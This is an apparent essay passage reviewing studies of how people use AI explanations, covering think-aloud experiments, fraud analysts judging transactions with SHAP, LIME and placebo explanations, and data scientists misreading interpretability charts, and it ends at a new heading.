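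Trust ratings do carry some information. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, people who reported more trust were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used its explanations more often, but this link was weak, with a correlation of 0.26, so trust accounted for about 7% of the variation. People who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A trust rating may therefore help predict whether people will follow an AI, but it doesn't show whether they should. To find that out, researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, two measures that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds in many current studies. A study of three fraud analysts found a gap between ratings and results among experts too.

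The advantage of examples over lists is less certain than the gap between ratings and results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which rule-based and example-based explanations both persuaded people to rely on wrong predictions, and neither significantly improved performance. Examples may have worked well for food because anyone can tell a churro from a sweet potato fry.

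### Eleven people thinking aloud

To find out why preferences and performance diverged, Buçinca and colleagues invited 11 people to do the decision task in person. All of them saw both kinds of explanation and thought aloud as they made each decision. Afterwards an interviewer asked which AI they preferred and why they trusted it or not. The researchers expected the same preferences as in the online decision experiment, but got preferences like those in the prediction experiment:

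| | Predicting the AI, online | Deciding, online | Deciding while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who compared the explanations | 183 | 65 | 11 |
| Preferred examples | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 |
| Trusted examples more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, examples against lists | 40% against 41% (predicting its answer) | 63% against 48% | No figures |

They think that talking caused the change, because people who have to voice their thoughts examine explanations they would otherwise skip. Thinking aloud would then make a decision task more like a prediction task. If they are right, expert interviews may have the same problem, because the seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer were also thinking aloud.

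Chance alone is not a likely explanation. If the true share preferring examples were 37%, as in the online decision experiment, the probability that at least 8 of 11 people would prefer them is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.37ᵏ × 0.63¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 11

which comes to about 2%. (C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 11.) The 37% is itself an estimate from 65 people, with an interval from about 26% to 49%. At 49% the probability would be about 10%, so chance isn't entirely out of the question.

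But thinking aloud was only one of several changes. The 11 participants, aged 23 to 29, were mostly graduate students in design, biomedical engineering and education, recruited through mailing lists. Students may like examples more than crowdworkers do, be more conscientious, or read everything on the screen because a researcher is in the room. Any of these could have produced the same result even if the participants had worked silently.

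The students' comments don't clearly support the researchers' account either. Many said examples made mistakes easier to spot, yet the students agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they saw examples, the reverse of the online result. Some hadn't noticed that the photos showed a different food, though people studying the explanations closely should have. The researchers give no counts for this, and the 11 participants saw only a few dozen mistakes between them.

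A silent control group would have tested whether thinking aloud changed the students' preferences. Half of the students, chosen at random, would think aloud during the task and half would work silently, in the same room with the same researcher. The study would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 37% preference from a 62% one.

### When talking changes thinking

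Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that thinking aloud changes how people think only if they have to report information they wouldn't otherwise attend to. They distinguished three levels of verbal report. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words, such as the steps of a sum. At Level 2, they put an image or another wordless thought into words, which takes time but adds nothing new. At Level 3, they have to produce something extra, such as a reason for what they did, and this can change what they do next.

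On this theory, thinking aloud alone gives people no reason to read an ingredient list they would skip when working silently. Buçinca and colleagues' explanation therefore works only if their participants reached Level 3.

The theory has a good deal of support. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who voiced their thoughts during a task with people who worked in silence. Plain thinking aloud had an effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03). People asked to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked in silence. All the methods tended to slow people down.

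Newer experiments have mostly found the same. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) assigned 99 people on a university campus to talk or stay silent while answering ten trick questions. One asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place, and the tempting wrong answer is first. If talking made people more analytical, those who talked should have fallen for fewer tricks, but the researchers detected no difference. A researcher was present for both groups, so the design isolates the effect of talking. With about 50 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

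Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud online while trying to make 24 from four numbers, and compared them with 60 who worked silently. The talkers solved 49% of the problems and the silent group 53% (p = 0.067), and talkers took about seven seconds longer per problem. The same problems were hard for both groups. The researchers dropped attempts in which talkers said nothing relevant. They could not apply that rule to the silent group, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

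None of this quite refutes Buçinca and colleagues. People have to think about a puzzle to solve it, but they can skip an explanation, so thinking aloud might affect whether they read explanations without affecting how well they solve puzzles. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review, also says that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task.

People who test software rarely keep to Levels 1 and 2. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, note that such tests typically invite reasons and opinions, and that having to give reasons can lead people to look for the option with the best reasons behind it rather than the best option. According to *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, the most popular usability test is now one where the moderator asks questions during the task. Participants also give reasons unprompted.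 One of Buçinca's students looked at a list with nuts and cream cheese and said, "Nuts are high in fat, so is dairy, so I agree with that."

That remark is a Level 3 report, so talking may well have had some effect in the food study. How much of the change in preference it caused is unknown.

### Talking afterwards

Researchers can avoid the problem by letting people work in silence and asking them to comment afterwards, usually while watching a recording of their own screen. In *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, Hertzum (2024) combined 29 studies comparing this method with talking during the task. With either method, people completed about the same share of tasks and researchers found about the same number of usability problems. People who commented afterwards probably gave more explanations and suggestions.

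Hertzum's result also counts slightly against the idea that talking transforms behaviour, since people who talked during the task succeeded no more often than people who worked silently. But the tasks involved using websites, games and office software, and success at those is weak evidence of which explanation someone prefers or whether they catch an AI's mistakes.

Commenting on a recording takes time and can be stressful. In one healthcare study in Hertzum's review, sessions took 87 minutes on average instead of 50, which is a lot to ask of a busy expert. Three of five frail elderly users found it so stressful to watch their own mistakes that the researchers stopped the sessions. Memory seems to be a smaller problem. In one study, 88% of the screen elements people mentioned matched what an eye tracker had recorded them looking at, and they had never looked at only 3%. Ericsson and Simon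 warn against general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people tend to answer them by inferring what they must have done. An interviewer could instead stop the recording at the churros and ask what the participant was thinking then.

Interviewers should ask participants which explanation they prefer straight after the silent task. Once participants have talked through the recording, they have examined explanations that they may have skipped the first time.

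Comparing people who think aloud with people who stay silent on a larger scale is also cheaper than it used to be. Wurgaft and colleagues transcribed their recordings with speech-recognition software and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, code the reasoning in nearly 5,000 attempts. This took less than two hours and cost $74, while they estimated that coding by hand would have taken 816 hours. The model agreed with the human coders somewhat less well than they agreed with each other, and remarks about food may be harder to code than arithmetic. But a study with 62 talkers and 62 silent participants would now be quite feasible, and the recordings would show how often the talkers mentioned the explanations.

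## Measured decisions and interviews from the same three fraud analysts

Unlike the people who judged plates of food, professional fraud analysts have experience with their task and a reason to care about getting it right, but there are few of them. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (first posted in 2022, published in 2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with a large online merchant where only three analysts were available. The three judged 3,500 transactions under seven conditions, rating their confidence as they went, and the researchers then interviewed each of them.

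### What the analysts do

The merchant's model gives each transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1000. The software approves transactions below 500, which are 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, another 3%. Analysts review most of the rest. They can see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the history of the card or account.

An analyst can approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may do more research or contact the customer. Escalation usually leads to the right answer but takes much longer. About 15% of the uncertain transactions that reach the analysts are fraudulent.

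### Seven versions of the screen

Each arm, or condition, of the experiment used a different version of the analysts' screen and its own 500 transactions. In the first arm, analysts saw only the transaction data, and in the second they also saw the model's score. Three further arms added an explanation of the score from TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees), TreeInterpreter or LIME. All three are feature attribution methods. The screen listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

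The last two arms had placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. If analysts had done better with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, comparing it with the placebos would have shown whether the content of the explanation helped or any list of features would have worked as well.

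The arm with only the score is just as necessary. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier trial in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen, with and without an AI system that explained its predictions. The anaesthetists did better with the system, but nobody tested them with the predictions alone, so the trial can't show that the explanations helped.

With three analysts and seven arms, the researchers couldn't assign each analyst to a single arm. They randomly assigned transactions instead, and all three analysts worked in every arm. This should spread hard cases evenly across the arms, and a slow analyst affects every arm, not just one. No analyst saw the same transaction twice, which matters because people remember a suspicious order. Randomising tasks is the usual solution when experts are scarce, and the Quizbowl experiment used a form of it.

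### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, but approving a stolen card is much worse for the merchant than turning away an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

They assumed that a customer whose order is declined has a 50% chance of giving up on the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back. They valued a customer's future purchases at three times the current one. Declining a legitimate sale therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. They put the cost of approving a fraud at three times its value, to cover the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. A legitimate sale that goes through is worth 1 + 3 = 4 times its value. This gives

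regret = (0.8 × legitimate sales declined + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all legitimate sales)

with everything in dollars.

In an invented example, two analysts review the same ten orders. Nine are legitimate and worth $100 each, and one is a fraud worth $200. The first analyst catches the fraud but declines two honest customers, so the regret is 0.8 × 200 / (4 × 900), or 4.4%. The second approves everything, so the regret is 3 × 200 / 3,600, or 16.7%, and this one mistake costs the merchant almost four times as much as the first analyst's two.

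With these weights, an analyst who has to approve or decline an order should decline it once the chance of fraud passes 0.8/3.8, or 21%. If the goal were accuracy, the threshold would be 50%. Accuracy also favors approving every transaction, which would have been right about 85% of the time in the experiment, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven arms.

### What the measurements showed

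| Screen | Regret | Mean time per decision | Time without the escalation penalty | Frauds declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 44 s | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 38 s | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 48 s | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 49 s | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s | 38.7% | 2.6% |
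| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 49 s | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 53 s | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The model's score cut the mean time per decision from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. Regret hardly changed, because the analysts mostly improved by declining fewer honest customers, and declining an honest customer is a cheaper mistake than missing a fraud. They caught about the same share of the frauds.

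Explanations made the results slightly worse. TreeSHAP raised the mean time to 67.3 seconds and TreeInterpreter to 65.6, both statistically significant increases. Regret did not improve significantly with any explanation and was a little higher in all three arms than with the score alone. The placebos gave much the same results as the real explanations.

For every escalated transaction, the researchers added 600 seconds as an assumed time for the senior analyst's work. The fourth column of the table gives the published means without this penalty. About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved come from fewer escalations, so the size of the saving depends heavily on whether ten minutes is a realistic estimate for each escalation. The slowdown from explanations depends less on this assumption, because about 10 of TreeSHAP's 16 extra seconds are the analysts' own time, roughly what it takes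 to read six lines and think about them. The analysts spent at least as long when the six lines were nonsense.

The study could easily have missed harm from explanations, because each arm had only about 75 frauds and the margin of error on a difference between two arms is about 16 percentage points. With every kind of explanation, real or placebo, the share of frauds that analysts caught was 9 to 19 points lower than with the score alone. The drop could be due to chance or the order of the arms, but a merchant would want to know whether explanations caused it before showing them to analysts.

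### What the analysts said

The analysts felt better informed than their results suggest. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% with the score, and adding explanations raised the share by more than 10 percentage points. They also tended to rate the available information more highly when they had explanations. More confident analysts would be expected to escalate fewer cases, but these analysts didn't.

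Practice may explain some of the rise in confidence, since the explanation arms came after the data-only and score-only arms. It can't explain all of it, because confidence fell back to about the score-only level when the analysts reached the placebos at the end. They also rated the information lower than when they had the data alone, although the placebo arms gave them the same data plus the score.

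The experts could tell real explanations from fake ones, but their decisions were no better with the real ones. The lay users who took advice on Social Security rated useful explanations and placebos about equally but did better with the useful ones. Ratings did not predict results in either study.

In the interviews, the analysts proposed using the explanations to change the page itself, so that they could focus on the relevant information and save time. In the experiment, the panel of features was added to a page they already had to read, which may be why it slowed them down. They also wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, so that they could learn over time when to trust them.

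Someone who saw only the confidence ratings would probably have kept the explanations, although the measured decisions favored dropping them. The analysts' proposal suggests keeping the calculation but changing how the screen uses it. Nobody has shown that this works, but it would be easy to test as an eighth arm.

The interviews also affected the main outcome measure, because the researchers set the costs in the regret formula partly by consulting the three analysts after the experiment. Choosing these costs after seeing the data is risky, though the researchers varied them and say their findings held. The analysts also said that in their real job they get feedback on their decisions and improve, while in the experiment they got none. The experiment's logs could not have shown this difference.

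### The same analysts a year earlier

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had already tested the same three analysts, using data from the same merchant and the same three explanation methods. Several of the researchers worked on both studies. The earlier study used 1,300 transactions, selected so that half were frauds. Analysts could only approve or decline, and the main measure of quality was plain accuracy. The study had no placebos or interviews.

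| | Accuracy, 2021 study | Accuracy, later study |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Score and explanations | 56.5% to 59.7% | 80.9% to 83.2% |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that showing the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. They were disappointed that analysts did best with no help from the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their own conclusion drastically different and say that the first study had credited explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. But the first study's 2021 paper reports that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The two studies therefore agree more closely on whether explanations add anything to a score than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

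The effect of the score did reverse, lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raising it by 6 in the second. Part of the first drop comes from the different share of frauds in each arm. The published percentages are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 transactions in the data-only arm and 104 among 196 in the score arm. Because the analysts approved most transactions, a higher share of frauds lowers accuracy even if error rates stay the same. If exactly half the transactions in each arm were frauds, the same error rates would give accuracies of about 60% with data only and 53% with the score.

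The balanced sample also affected the ranking. If frauds had made up 15% of the transactions, as they do in the analysts' real work, the 2021 error rates would have produced an accuracy of 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would have ranked first instead of in the middle. This assumes that analysts behave the same way when frauds are rarer, which is doubtful.

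In one 2021 result, the analysts' own judgement matched the measured times. They disagreed more with the statement that the explanation helped them decide faster when it came from LIME than when it came from the other two methods, and their decisions were slowest with LIME, at 50 seconds against 43 and 46. The researchers suspect that LIME's explanations bored the analysts. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features across all its explanations, and one feature appeared in about 90% of the explanations. In the later study, however, decisions were fastest with LIME.

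### Many decisions, three people

The experiment has 3,500 decisions, but they come from three people, and more decisions can't make up for that. Suppose explanations slow some analysts more than others. The uncertainty in the average slowdown is then roughly

√(d²/A + 2v²/N)

where d is how much the slowdown varies between analysts, A is the number of analysts, v is how much decision times vary between transactions, and N is the number of transactions per arm. If d is 10 seconds and v is 100, three analysts and 500 transactions give an uncertainty of 8.6 seconds. Ten times as many transactions would reduce it only to 6.1, and no number of transactions could bring it below 5.8. With 30 analysts and the original 500 transactions, it would be 6.6.

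The researchers fitted a regression that allows for each analyst's usual speed, and the slowdowns from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter barely changed. They take this as confirmation that randomising transactions among three analysts is sound. The regression is a good check that the slowest analyst didn't produce the result, but it is little evidence of whether a fourth analyst would react like these three. There is some sign in the 2021 study that analysts differ, but it is inconclusive because it comes from a small set of transactions that all three judged. They agreed fairly often when they saw only the data, but no more than chance would predict once they saw the score.

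Having only three analysts matters less for the merchant deciding what to put on its own screens, because Amarasinghe and colleagues used every analyst available in that setting. A different merchant could only guess whether the results apply to its own analysts.

### Arms in a fixed order

The analysts first saw only the data, then the score, then each explanation in turn, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. The team had chosen this order in 2021 so that analysts could get used to one new piece of information at a time. As a result, every comparison mixes the effect of the screen with the effects of practice, habit and tiredness.

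This weakens some conclusions more than others. Practice usually makes people faster, so it may account for part of the time the score appeared to save. It can't account for the slowdown when explanations were introduced, though tiredness might. The researchers suggest that analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos, which would explain why TreeSHAP seemed slower than the random features. But the difference comes from escalations, and without the 600-second penalty the two arms took about the same time.

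The analysts' approval rate also drifted upward, from 72% of transactions in the first arm to 81% in the second and about 86% in the two placebo arms at the end. They may have been responding to what was on the screen, or they may have become more lenient as the experiment went on.

The software could have picked the version of the screen at random for each transaction, as in Quizbowl. Analysts who have seen hundreds of scores may then judge the data-only cases differently, but the drift would affect all arms equally. A smaller change would be to give each analyst the three explanation methods in a different order. The easiest change would be to finish with another hundred transactions showing only the score. If the analysts were as fast and as willing to decline as they had been the first time, practice and tiredness probably would not explain the results in between.

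### Logs from professionals at work

Both fraud studies replayed old transactions. To see how professionals use explanations when the outcome is real, researchers have to log software in daily use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) did this with an AI assistant in a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether network alerts are real attacks. The assistant looks up evidence in several systems, takes screenshots and drafts a report. Unlike SHAP, which scores features, it explains a conclusion by showing every reasoning step and the raw result of every lookup, so analysts can trace a claim to its source.

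Two researchers first worked shifts in the centre as ordinary analysts. They then gave the assistant to experienced staff and compared its logs with the reports analysts filed on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. The researchers coded the records separately and agreed on 99% of the decisions.

Analysts attached all of the assistant's screenshots to their report in 78 of the 108 cases. They used its text word for word in 35 and wrote their own report from scratch in 10. They did more than pass the drafts on, since they overrode a recommendation and took no action in 34 cases and added their own screenshots in 51. An analyst asked the assistant for an explanation in only one case.

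The analysts may still have found the explanations useful, because the reasoning steps were already on the screen and the records don't show whether anyone read them. The screenshots are ambiguous too, since analysts have to attach evidence to their reports anyway and may have reused the screenshots to save time. Using the assistant was voluntary, so the 108 alerts may be the ones that suited it, and three of the six analysts supplied 100 of them. Nobody independently checked whether the final verdicts were right. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a larger log of 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, but that log also lacks a measure of decision quality.

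The researchers say that a controlled experiment was not feasible in the centre. It might have been feasible to randomise the alerts with little disruption. The software could fold up the reasoning steps for a random half of the alerts and log when an analyst opened the steps. Outside analysts could then review a sample of closed alerts without knowing which half each one came from.

Counting how often people open an explanation is not enough to determine why they do or don't open it. In study sessions for a tool that explains security flaws in code, *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) found that 6 of 16 participants opened the optional longer explanation, 12 times in all. The researchers infer that the short version was usually enough, but participants may also have been short of time or not have noticed the option. *Spotting (and Missing)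 Algorithmic Bias* (2026), which tested a tool for judging whether a model is fair, found no correlation between usage logs and how well people understood the tool, because curious people and confused people both hover over things.

Eye tracking can show where people look, which clicks can't. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of an AI's advice, and four of them linked explanations to more trust or a greater willingness to act on the advice. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were, but they drew people's eyes away from the shift plan, which participants needed to check. If the fraud analysts' attention shifted in the same way, that would help explain why they caught no more fraud.

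### Field experiments with more people

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled comparison at a large fashion company, where employees received advice from either a model they could inspect or one they couldn't. They accepted advice more often from the model they couldn't inspect, which MIT Sloan's account describes as harder to question. An explanation may therefore give experienced staff something to dispute.

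Written explanations had the opposite effect on people who were choosing between health innovations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 non-experts screened 48 real competition entries. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with its reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the recommendation alone improved decision quality, while the written reasons made people follow the AI more without improving quality. Like the fraud study, this experiment could separate the value of the advice from the value of the explanation only because one group got the advice without the reasons.

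## Interviews first, then a survey: data scientists using interpretability tools

The researchers in the fraud study interviewed their analysts after the experiment, too late to change its design. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) started with interviews in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study of whether data scientists can find faults in data and models with interpretability tools, which explain models to the people who build them. They interviewed six data scientists, then watched 11 working with a tool, and then surveyed 197, using the results of each step in the next.

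### Faults planted in a dataset

The six interviewees worked at a large technology company, and each spent about 40 minutes describing what goes wrong when they build and check models. Kaur and colleagues sorted their answers into six common problems. Five are problems with the data, such as missing values that someone has filled in badly, and the sixth is the difficulty of improving a model from only a few of its mistakes. The researchers admit that six people can't supply a complete list, but this one fits earlier research.

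Next, the researchers built the six problems into a test. They took a public dataset from the 1994 US census, altered some of the data, and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset, as a careless colleague might do to fill in missing ages. The predictions then spiked at age 38.

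Kaur and colleagues planted the faults, so they knew the right answers and could count how many faults each person found. The GAM Changer study had no right answers to check against.

They recruited 11 people through a mailing list at a large technology company and gave each a notebook (a web page for running code) with the data, a model and a randomly chosen tool. Six people got a GAM and its curves, and five got SHAP charts of a different model. After a short tutorial, participants explored the data and answered ten questions, six of them aimed at the problems. The scoring was generous, and participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests.

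| Problem | What participants faced | Found by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age 38 filled in for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 | 15% to 65% |
| Outdated data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 of 11 | 62% to 98% |
| Duplicated categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate kinds of job | 1 of 11 | 2% to 38% |
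| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, as a name and as a number | 3 of 11 | 10% to 57% |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in blocks of 30 | 3 of 11 | 10% to 57% |
| Too little evidence for debugging | 20 wrong predictions and a request for ways to improve the model | 8 of 11 | 43% to 90% |

The two problems that most participants found were easy to spot. Asking them whether a model from 1994 would work today gave them a strong hint. The other four problems were in the data, and participants had to notice them in the charts. They did so in 11 of 44 possible cases.

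They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant who saw the spike at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the top confidence rating. But the test and SHAP both used the same altered data, so their agreement was not evidence that the data were sound.

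Participants may do better at work, since most of them didn't know this dataset and had some reason to assume that the data in a notebook prepared by researchers were in order. The study also had no group without a tool, so the counts can't show whether the tools helped people find faults or distracted them.

### The survey

The survey used the same data, models and tools. Respondents could not run code, so Kaur and colleagues showed them images of the charts and the results of commands that people had often run in the observed sessions. Respondents answered four multiple-choice questions about reading the charts, rated their confidence, explained their answers in writing, and rated how ready the model was for real use.

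In the observed sessions, some of the 11 participants seemed to trust the tools simply because they produced charts. To test this, the researchers rearranged the feature names for about half of the survey respondents, chosen at random, so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. If people trust any chart, they should trust the nonsensical ones just as much.

The researchers received 253 responses and discarded 56 that contained gibberish or the same text in every box. The remaining 197 people fell into four groups of 46 to 51, one for each combination of tool and type of chart. The researchers had published their planned comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

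| Outcome | GAM or SHAP | Normal or nonsensical charts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the charts correctly | Better with GAM | No difference |
| Confidence in own understanding | Higher with GAM | No difference |
| Mental effort | Lower with GAM | No difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower with GAM when the charts were nonsensical | Lower with nonsensical charts |
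| Voicing suspicions | No difference | No difference |
| Rating the model ready for deployment | No difference | No difference |

"No difference" here means that the researchers detected none. The results mildly favor GAMs, but several of the researchers had helped write the GAM library, and the two tools explained different models.

Nonsensical charts made respondents doubt the model, but these doubts didn't change their ratings of whether it was ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents gave it a high rating, 14% were neutral and 18% gave it a low one. This is weak evidence of what data scientists would do at work, because the ratings had no consequences and respondents couldn't run their usual checks.

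The evidence that people misread the charts is stronger. Each chart had an axis showing the score the tool gives a feature. Only 1.9% of respondents could explain this score on the chart of overall feature importance, and another 1.9% could partly explain it. About 48% just repeated the label, and another 48% got it wrong, often by mistaking the score for the model's prediction. (These percentages can't be based on all 197 people, since three people would be 1.5% and four would be 2.0%, so some answers were probably left out.) The standard for a correct explanation was strict, but data scientists who mistake a feature's score for a prediction will draw wrong conclusions from the chart.

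### What survived the move to a larger sample

The interview participants' confusion about the numbers on the charts was also very common among survey respondents, as was their habit of building a story around whatever the chart showed. One respondent who was given nonsensical charts said it "makes actual sense" that a married, college-educated white person should have a high income.

The survey could not test two findings from the interviews. Several of the 11 interviewees said they trusted the tools for being popular and publicly available. Kaur and colleagues repeat this in their conclusions, but the evidence comes only from those few people, because every survey respondent saw a well-known tool. Telling half the respondents that the tool was a student's prototype would have tested whether popularity affects trust. Two of the 11 interviewees had also largely given up on the tools. The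 survey showed everyone the same images, so it couldn't measure how many people would stop using the tools.

Some written answers were puzzling, and nobody could ask the respondents what they meant. One refused to deploy the model because there was "no overall test score". Another wanted to deploy it because "the numbers" seemed good, and an interviewer would have asked which numbers. An interviewer could also have asked the respondent who found the nonsensical charts sensible whether they had missed the strange order of the features or noticed it and explained it away. A clearer chart might fix the first mistake but not the second.

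The survey found some patterns that interviews with 11 people could not have shown. Respondents with more machine-learning experience were less confident in the model. Kaur and colleagues call this correlation strong, but at −0.27 it accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The correlation between respondents' confidence in their understanding and their accuracy in reading the charts was stronger, at 0.49, so self-reports were useful in this study.

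### A group without the tools

Four years later, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people who had no explanation tool. In the study, 119 people with machine-learning experience worked with the same census data and two of the same faults, the filled-in ages and the doubled education feature. One group used only an ordinary notebook. Two groups got GAM or SHAP charts, and two got interactive tools that let users change a person's data and see how the prediction changes. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

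| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 19.7 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 22 | 3.3 | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool (interactive) | 23 | 4.6 | 42% |

People with tools were much faster and less accurate. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with tools scored barely above that, but they were often drawn to a wrong option that looked right in the chart rather than guessing. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. They had hoped interactive tools would make people think harder. People reported more mental effort with them than with static charts but were no more accurate.

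The questions may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers had written a wrong option for each one that seemed obvious to anyone looking at the charts. People without charts were less likely to be misled by it. The group without tools also had access to some explanations through its hints, and its members opened three of the five hints on average. The result may therefore show that people learn more from explanations they have to work for.

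Two findings from the 2020 survey look weaker after this experiment. GAM charts no longer had a clear advantage over SHAP charts, although the questions were different. Experience with machine learning did not stop people from settling for plausible answers, and it made them only slightly less drawn to the option that looked right in the chart.

### Could researchers repeat the survey today?

A survey of specialists depends on the respondents being specialists, and this is now much harder to check. For *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), the researchers advertised on public forums for data scientists and screened them with a validated test of AI knowledge. 400 people responded with high scores, and a survey would have counted them as experts. When the researchers began interviewing them, most turned out to know far less than their scores implied, and participants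 were using generative AI during the sessions.

Naqvi and colleagues discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. They required participants to keep their cameras on and asked them to describe their usual work. Of 290 new respondents, 108 qualified and 23 completed the study, 12 of them experts and 11 novices.

The experts tended to distrust SHAP, and several blamed it for faults that were in the data or the model. Novices treated its charts as the truth. They scored slightly higher than the experts on ten questions about the model (81% versus 74%), but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The experts were all 30 or younger, so the study doesn't show how people with decades of practice use these tools.

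### Three ways to combine methods

Kaur and colleagues used a mixed-methods design. *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs* (Fetters, Curry and Creswell, 2013) describes three basic kinds, which differ mainly in the order of the qualitative and quantitative work.

In an exploratory sequential design, researchers start with interviews and use them to decide what to measure. In one study of computing devices in medical education, researchers interviewed students, doctors in training and teachers, picked out the main ideas, and measured these in an online survey. This order suits new topics, because people who write a survey without interviews can only ask about problems they have already thought of.

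Researchers can also stop after the interviews. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that people often use explanations to build trust between colleagues, as well as to understand a model. This would be hard to see in Kaur and colleagues' survey, which tested individuals working alone. But without a follow-up survey, it is unclear how common this use is.

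An explanatory sequential design reverses this order. Researchers collect numbers first, then use interviews to explain them. In one study of surgery, patients completed questionnaires about pain, anxiety and depression, and the researcher then explored the same subjects in interviews. The fraud study roughly followed this order. The weakness is that interviewers may learn about something important when it is too late to measure it.

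In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of data over the same period and compare them. They should plan the comparison beforehand, for example by covering the same subjects in the questionnaire and the interview. *Understanding patient experiences of a community-based intervention to improve bowel screening uptake* (2026) puts survey figures and interview themes side by side in one table. In the survey, 22% of people said they had not known how to complete the home test kit. The interviews also showed that some people had mistaken the kit for a COVID test, which suggests changing the packaging as well as the instructions.

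According to *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* (Lorenzini, Osorio-Galeano and colleagues, 2024), interviews before an experiment can help researchers choose what to measure, interviews during it can show whether people receive the treatment as planned, and interviews afterwards can help explain the results. For an explanation tool, interviews during the experiment might reveal that half the participants never opened the explanations.

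### When interviews and numbers disagree

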